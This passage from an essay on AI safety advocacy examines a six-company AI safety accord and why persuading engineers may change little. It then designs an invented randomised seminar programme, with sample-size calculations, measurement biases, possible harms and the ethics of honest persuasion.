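But the deadlines have the same weakness as the chemical industry's codes, because they mostly cover what companies set up rather than how safe their models are. A company could meet the audit deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A report delivered in 2028 may describe models that nobody uses any more. Mills adds that AI systems are so complex, and companies run so many AI agents, that auditing them in real time will be extremely hard.

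The accord also doesn't bind rivals that haven't signed, and all six signers are American. Nor does it commit them to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Since the summer, Trump has repeated that he won't slow AI down, so the companies have less reason to fear strict American rules than DuPont had in 1986. But the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The European Union already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, though it doesn't limit how quickly they can improve those models.

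The accord would be much closer to the nuclear system if auditors had to report serious problems to an agency that could delay a release. For now, researchers could test whether it works by comparing signers with the most similar companies that didn't sign. But the accord has only six signers, and the companies outside it are very different, so that comparison will be far weaker than King and Lenox's, which covered thousands of plants. It would help if the auditors used the same tests at every company and published the results.

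### Why a convinced employee may change nothing

Suppose an engineer becomes convinced that her company should delay its next model. She has a 50% chance of convincing her manager, who then has a 40% chance of convincing the chief executive. If rivals aren't delaying theirs, a convinced chief executive has a 5% chance of ordering the delay. Multiplied together, these give her a 1% chance of success.

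Even if better communication raised the first two figures to 100%, her chance would be only 5%. A rule that bound every rival might instead raise the last figure from 5% to 50%. Her chance would then be 10% without better communication, or 50% with it. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why persuasion and rules achieve more together than separately. They also illustrate why persuading staff can achieve less than people hope at a company like Anthropic, where the chief executive already agrees that the danger is serious.

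Umoh observes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed in September depended on the whole industry coordinating. Amodei had been convinced of the danger for years and still wasn't offering to stop alone.

Umoh describes the employee's choice using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between *exit* (leaving) and *voice* (staying and trying to change things). Neither removes the pressure from rivals. If she leaves, the company can hire someone else, and if she stays and objects, her manager may agree with her but still say that the release can't wait.

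She may have more influence over the conditions than over the release date. She could help an outside auditor choose tests that the company's models might fail, or work on a cheaper way to control them, so that a company loses less by being careful. Steed and McFarland had spent years measuring CFC production and studying the atmosphere before their managers asked what to do, and by the time the politics changed, they had an answer that DuPont could afford.

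## Measuring whether it worked, and spotting harm

If ten engineers move to safety work in the year after a speaker visits their company, some might have moved anyway, because of an accident, a new manager or an interesting vacancy. To find out how many, the speaker needs a similar group of engineers who didn't hear the talk, and has to decide before the visit what to count.

### An invented programme

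The company and programme in this example are invented. The company develops AI models and has 5,000 staff. A safety charity pays for a series of seminars there, and a university team collects the results so that neither the charity nor the company judges its own work.

| Decision | What the organisers choose |
|---|---|
| Listener | An employee who accepts that AI could be dangerous but has never discussed with her team when they would stop |
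| Request | Spend half a working day helping to write a stopping rule, meaning a test result that would make her team halt work on a model |
| Wording | A worrying test result from the company's own model, then a plain statement that the speaker thinks such failures could end in human extinction and that others put the chance much lower |
| Messenger | The colleague who ran the test, with an outside researcher to help answer questions |
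| Format | A 90-minute seminar for 25 people, with separate sessions for managers |
| Main outcome | The share who sign up when the company offers the half-day to all staff three months later |

Everyone gets an invitation explaining that there are two seminars on responsible AI development and that the order in which each person attends them will be random. The comparison seminar, on protecting customers' data, is what Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017) call a placebo in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*. It serves the same purpose as the recycling conversations in the Miami canvassing trial, because both groups have given up the 90 minutes.

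The organisers give the university team their written plan before the first seminar. Otherwise, the organisers could measure many outcomes and report only those that improved. If they measured 20 unrelated outcomes and the seminar did nothing, there would still be about a 64% chance that at least one looked statistically significant.

### How many people it takes

Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

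n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people needed in each group, p₁ is the share who would sign up without the safety seminar, and p₂ is the share who would sign up after it. The usual choice for z₁ is 1.96, which gives 5% significance, or a 5% chance of finding a difference if the seminar does nothing. The usual choice for z₂ is 0.84, which gives 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it exists.

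The organisers need about 1,530 people in each group to detect a rise from 40% to 45%. The part in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.2475 = 0.4875, and dividing it by 0.05² gives 195. Multiplying that by 2.80², which is about 7.85, gives the group size.

| Rise to detect | People in each group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 770 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,530 | 3,060 |
| 40% to 42% | 9,490 | 18,980 |

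Most staff at a company of 5,000 won't take part, so the company is probably too small for the middle row. The best guide to participation is a trial reported in *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019). A large global organisation emailed 10,983 employees about an hour-long online course, and 3,016 (27%) began it. At that rate, the invented company would supply about 1,370 people, or 685 in each group, and the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be about 7.5 points. Even if all 5,000 took part, the smallest reliably detectable rise would be about 4 points, and the climate messages described earlier that worked at all moved attitudes by only 1 to 4 points.

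A disappointing result from one company would therefore be hard to interpret. If 44% of the seminar group signed up and 40% of the other group did, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 9 percentage points, so the seminar could have done slight harm or worked very well.

The organisers also shouldn't divide all 5,000 staff into two halves and invite only one. If about a quarter of the invited half attended, a 5-point effect on attendees would appear as a difference of just over 1 point between the halves. Similarly, Broockman and colleagues calculate that canvassers trying to detect a 5-point effect on voters need about 3,200 people if they reach everyone they try to reach, and 80,000 if they reach a fifth.

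**Surveying people twice.** Surveying people before and after the seminar reduces the number needed, because each person's first answer helps predict their second. If the correlation between the two answers is r, the organisers need only 1 − r² times as many people. In a canvassing experiment on abortion, Broockman and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 for single questions and 0.9 for several questions combined into one score. At those correlations, a study that would otherwise need 1,530 people in each group would need about 1,150 with a single question or 290 with a combined score. The reduction might be smaller for AI, since opinions about abortion are unusually stable. Nobody can sign up for the half-day before the company offers it, so the first survey reduces the number needed to measure sign-ups only if its answers predict who will sign up.

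Asking for people's views before they see the message could also prompt them to think about the subject, or to keep their later answers consistent with their first. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler examined such concerns by rerunning six classic political experiments on 13,163 Americans, and they still favour asking twice in most cases (*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, 2025).

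**Pooling companies.** Three companies of this size would supply about 4,100 people, enough to detect a 5-point rise. The organisers should assign people to seminars within each company and then combine the results. Assigning whole companies to one seminar or the other would require far more people, because colleagues tend to resemble one another. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. With 1,370 people per company and a ρ of only 0.01, detecting a 5-point rise would take about 34 companies, which is more than the number of frontier AI companies.

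Assigning whole teams is more practical, and it stops people from passing the seminar's message to teammates in the comparison group. *Evaluation of an intervention to promote walking during the commute to work* describes a trial that assigned whole workplaces for this reason, planning for eight people in each and a ρ of 0.15. With those figures, the seminar's organisers would need about twice as many people as they would if they assigned individuals. But assigning individuals allows spillover, which shrinks the difference between the groups and so also raises the number of people needed. If more than about 30% of the seminar's effect spread to teammates, assigning teams would need fewer people.

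### Errors that flatter a campaign

Without a comparison group, organisers may credit their seminar with a rise in concern that the news caused. Public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks describe. Anyone who surveyed engineers that August and again in late September might well have found more concern the second time, regardless of which seminar the engineers had attended.

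Volunteers often agree with the speaker already. Assigning them at random makes the comparison fair, but the result still applies only to people who volunteer. If 27% of staff volunteered, and the seminar raised sign-ups by 10 points among them but did nothing for anyone else, giving it to all the volunteers would raise sign-ups across the company by less than 3 points.

Drop-outs can create an apparent gain when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 40 of 100 people are worried when a seminar begins, and 20 of the 60 who aren't worried leave before the final questionnaire. The share who are worried rises from 40% to 50%. At the Harvard event on extinction, Kestin and Soares collected 129 surveys beforehand but could match only 89 of them to a survey completed afterwards. If the other 40 people had lowered their risk estimates by 14 points on average, the gain would have vanished. They probably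 didn't, but nobody knows. Sign-ups for the half-day avoid this problem because the company has a record for everyone who still works there.

People may also say what they think the speaker wants to hear. Chang and colleagues, who asked employees about their attitudes at the end of the course, acknowledge that this could explain some of the improvement. At an AI company, answers could be biased in either direction, since an employee who suspects her manager will read them may understate her concern. A later survey by the university team that doesn't mention the seminar should reduce both problems.

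*Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) describes an experiment that surveyed Americans four times, with 2,898 still taking part at the end. Reading science coverage of climate change made their beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action, but both effects faded with time, and reading sceptical opinion articles could weaken them. AI engineers hear sceptical opinions from colleagues every week, so a questionnaire handed out at the end of a seminar will probably overstate the effect that remains after three months.

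### Measuring more than belief

A campaign can change what people believe without changing what they do. In the experiment in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 climate sceptics read newspaper articles. Those about climate change increased belief in its urgency by 0.23 standard deviations, but raised a combined score for beliefs, policy support, action and donations by only 0.07. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, telling people what scientists think changed their beliefs in the short run but did not increase donations of real money.

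The trial by Chang and colleagues is more relevant, because it took place inside one organisation. The course taught employees to recognise and overcome stereotypes, mainly about women, and improved their stated attitudes by about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations. Over the following months, without mentioning the course, the organisation invited them to mentor colleagues, nominate someone for an award and talk to a new recruit. Overall, the course had no detectable effect on how many women they chose or how willing they were to help a female recruit.

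The bias course did change behaviour in some groups. For every five American women who took it, about one more woman was invited to a mentoring coffee. Attitudes changed most in groups that began less supportive of women, while behaviour changed most in groups that were already supportive. If AI staff respond similarly, a seminar might make sceptics more worried and get worried people to act. Organisers who measured only worry would miss the change in action, which may matter more.

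These measures would tell the organisers more than another question about p(doom).

| Measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Working hours moved to safety research | A manager may relabel work the team was already doing |
| Concerns that staff raise formally, and how many the company answers | A rise could mean more problems or more willingness to report them |
| Half-days given to writing stopping rules | Some people may go to please a manager |
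| Part of a bonus given up to pay for outside testing | $1,000 is a small sacrifice for a millionaire |

Public signatures are cheaper to count, but a signature costs little when the chief executive has already signed.

### Signs of harm

A seminar can also make things worse. The organisers should look for the following harms from the start, because some would look like success in an ordinary survey.

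| Possible harm | Early sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Worried staff leave and the rest care less | Average concern falls although few individuals have changed their answers | People do leave, but the effect on those who stay is a conjecture |
| Staff learn the right phrases without changing conduct | Survey answers improve while hours and sign-ups stay flat | The diversity-training trial, by analogy |
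| Colleagues fall silent | Anonymous and named answers move further apart | Conjecture |
| Concern turns to despair | More people say that nothing they do at work matters | Weak evidence from climate messages |
| Belief in the danger becomes a reason to race | Worried staff increasingly want the company to go faster | Accounts by insiders, with no proof that outreach contributes |

Associated Press (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have had high-profile resignations over safety. Colleagues who stay don't necessarily care less. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, publicly supported some of Coxon's claims after he left. Marks wrote that more senior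 employees are more concerned. Two researchers' public statements don't show how average opinion changed. The university team could measure that by surveying the same people over time, including those who leave, and asking their replacements the same questions.

The seminars could make staff on either side less willing to speak up. Sceptics might stop pointing out mistakes in the safety team's work if the seminars made concern the respectable view, and worried staff might keep quiet if managers disliked the seminars. To check for this, the university team could survey staff before and after the seminars, each time asking a random half to answer anonymously and the other half to give their names.

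*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on despair. In that study, a gloomy climate message reduced tree planting. It also seemed to reduce support for climate policy among people who began with little or moderate belief in climate change. But despair may not explain the drop in tree planting, because the messages that reduced it also took the longest, and people may have run out of time. To spot despair, the organisers could ask staff whether anything they can do at work would reduce the risk, and watch whether worried people begin to answer no.

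People who believe AI is dangerous can take that as a reason to build it faster. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic know how serious the danger is, yet feel "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect no rival to be as responsible. Marks listed fear of less responsible competitors, along with commercial pressure, among the reasons companies keep building. An engineer who leaves the seminar more frightened might therefore work longer hours on the next model. The organisers should ask attendees how fast they think AI should be built, as well as how dangerous they think it is. If worry and support for going faster both rise, the seminar may have increased the risk it was meant to reduce.

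Small harms are as hard to detect as small benefits. In the trial by Chang and colleagues, about 77% of those who began the course answered the attitude questions. At the same rate, the invented company would have roughly 530 respondents in each group. If 10% of staff normally feel despair and the seminar raises that to 14%, the survey would have only about an even chance of detecting the increase. The organisers should also interview people, including some who walked out. They should agree in advance what would make them stop, and even one employee losing a project because of something she said in a seminar would be enough.

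### Ethical limits

Some methods, such as making an engineer feel guilty in front of her friends, persuade people equally well whether or not the message is true. Giving her the test data and letting her look for mistakes works much better when the claim is true than when it is false, so honest organisers have good reason to prefer it, even if guilt would persuade more people.

They shouldn't deceive anyone about the purpose of a conversation or slip arguments into an unrelated one, and the chatbot experiment suggests that hidden persuasion may not work anyway. Measurement can involve deception too. The organisation that worked with Chang and colleagues created its mentoring and award schemes for the study without telling employees that they were connected to it. That made the results more believable, but AI staff who discovered a similar arrangement might feel spied on. The organisers of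 the invented programme could tell people when they sign up that the university team will count their participation in some company activities over the next six months. That reveals less than naming the half-day, but it gives people a real chance to refuse.

Speakers are tempted to exaggerate because the accurate version can sound weak. Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", which is alarming enough. The claim that nobody has made any progress is easier to remember, but an engineer who works on those methods will know it is false.

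Responding is riskier for some staff than for others. An engineer on a work visa could lose her right to stay in the country along with her job, while a colleague could simply retire. So the speaker shouldn't ask for a show of hands, collect signatures in the room or urge anyone to resign on the spot. The university team should withhold individual answers from the employer and avoid publishing results for very small teams, where a manager could guess who said what.

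The invitation should say that a safety charity is paying, so that staff can consider this when deciding whether to come. The speaker should also disclose his own stake at the start.

The speaker also has to be ready to be proved wrong. If an engineer at the sixth seminar shows that the model failed the worrying test because of a bug in the test, he should check her claim. If she is right, he should remove the example before the seventh seminar and write to everyone who attended the first six. This will spoil the experiment a little, since later groups will hear a different talk, but repeating a claim he knows is false would be much worse. The organisers can record the date of the change and analyse the two versions separately.

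### Softening the message

There is a reasonable case for leaving extinction out of the first seminar. An engineer may stop listening if she hears a claim she finds absurd. If she instead spends an hour on a real monitoring failure, she may work out the larger danger herself, and she would trust that conclusion more because she reached it without pressure. The milder claim is also easier to support with evidence.

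If a speaker talks only about monitoring failures, a listener may reasonably take him at his word, fix the monitor and think the problem solved. If she later finds out that he expects extinction, she may wonder what else he left out. The milder message could also attract people who wouldn't accept the real argument. Suppose 30 of 100 listeners accept that models need better monitoring, while only 12 of another 100 accept that AI could kill everyone. The mild version looks more than twice as effective. But if only five of the 30 would support delaying a dangerous model, compared with ten of the 12, a speaker who wants delay has gained twice as many supporters with the blunt version.

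I would have the speaker choose the order and tone to suit the audience, but state his real view before the seminar ends. This is partly a judgement about honesty, but the organisers can still test for any drawbacks. They could have him present the extinction claim to half the groups in the first five minutes and to the other half near the end, then ask everyone what he fears. If many people in either half say he fears a data breach, he has softened the message too much.
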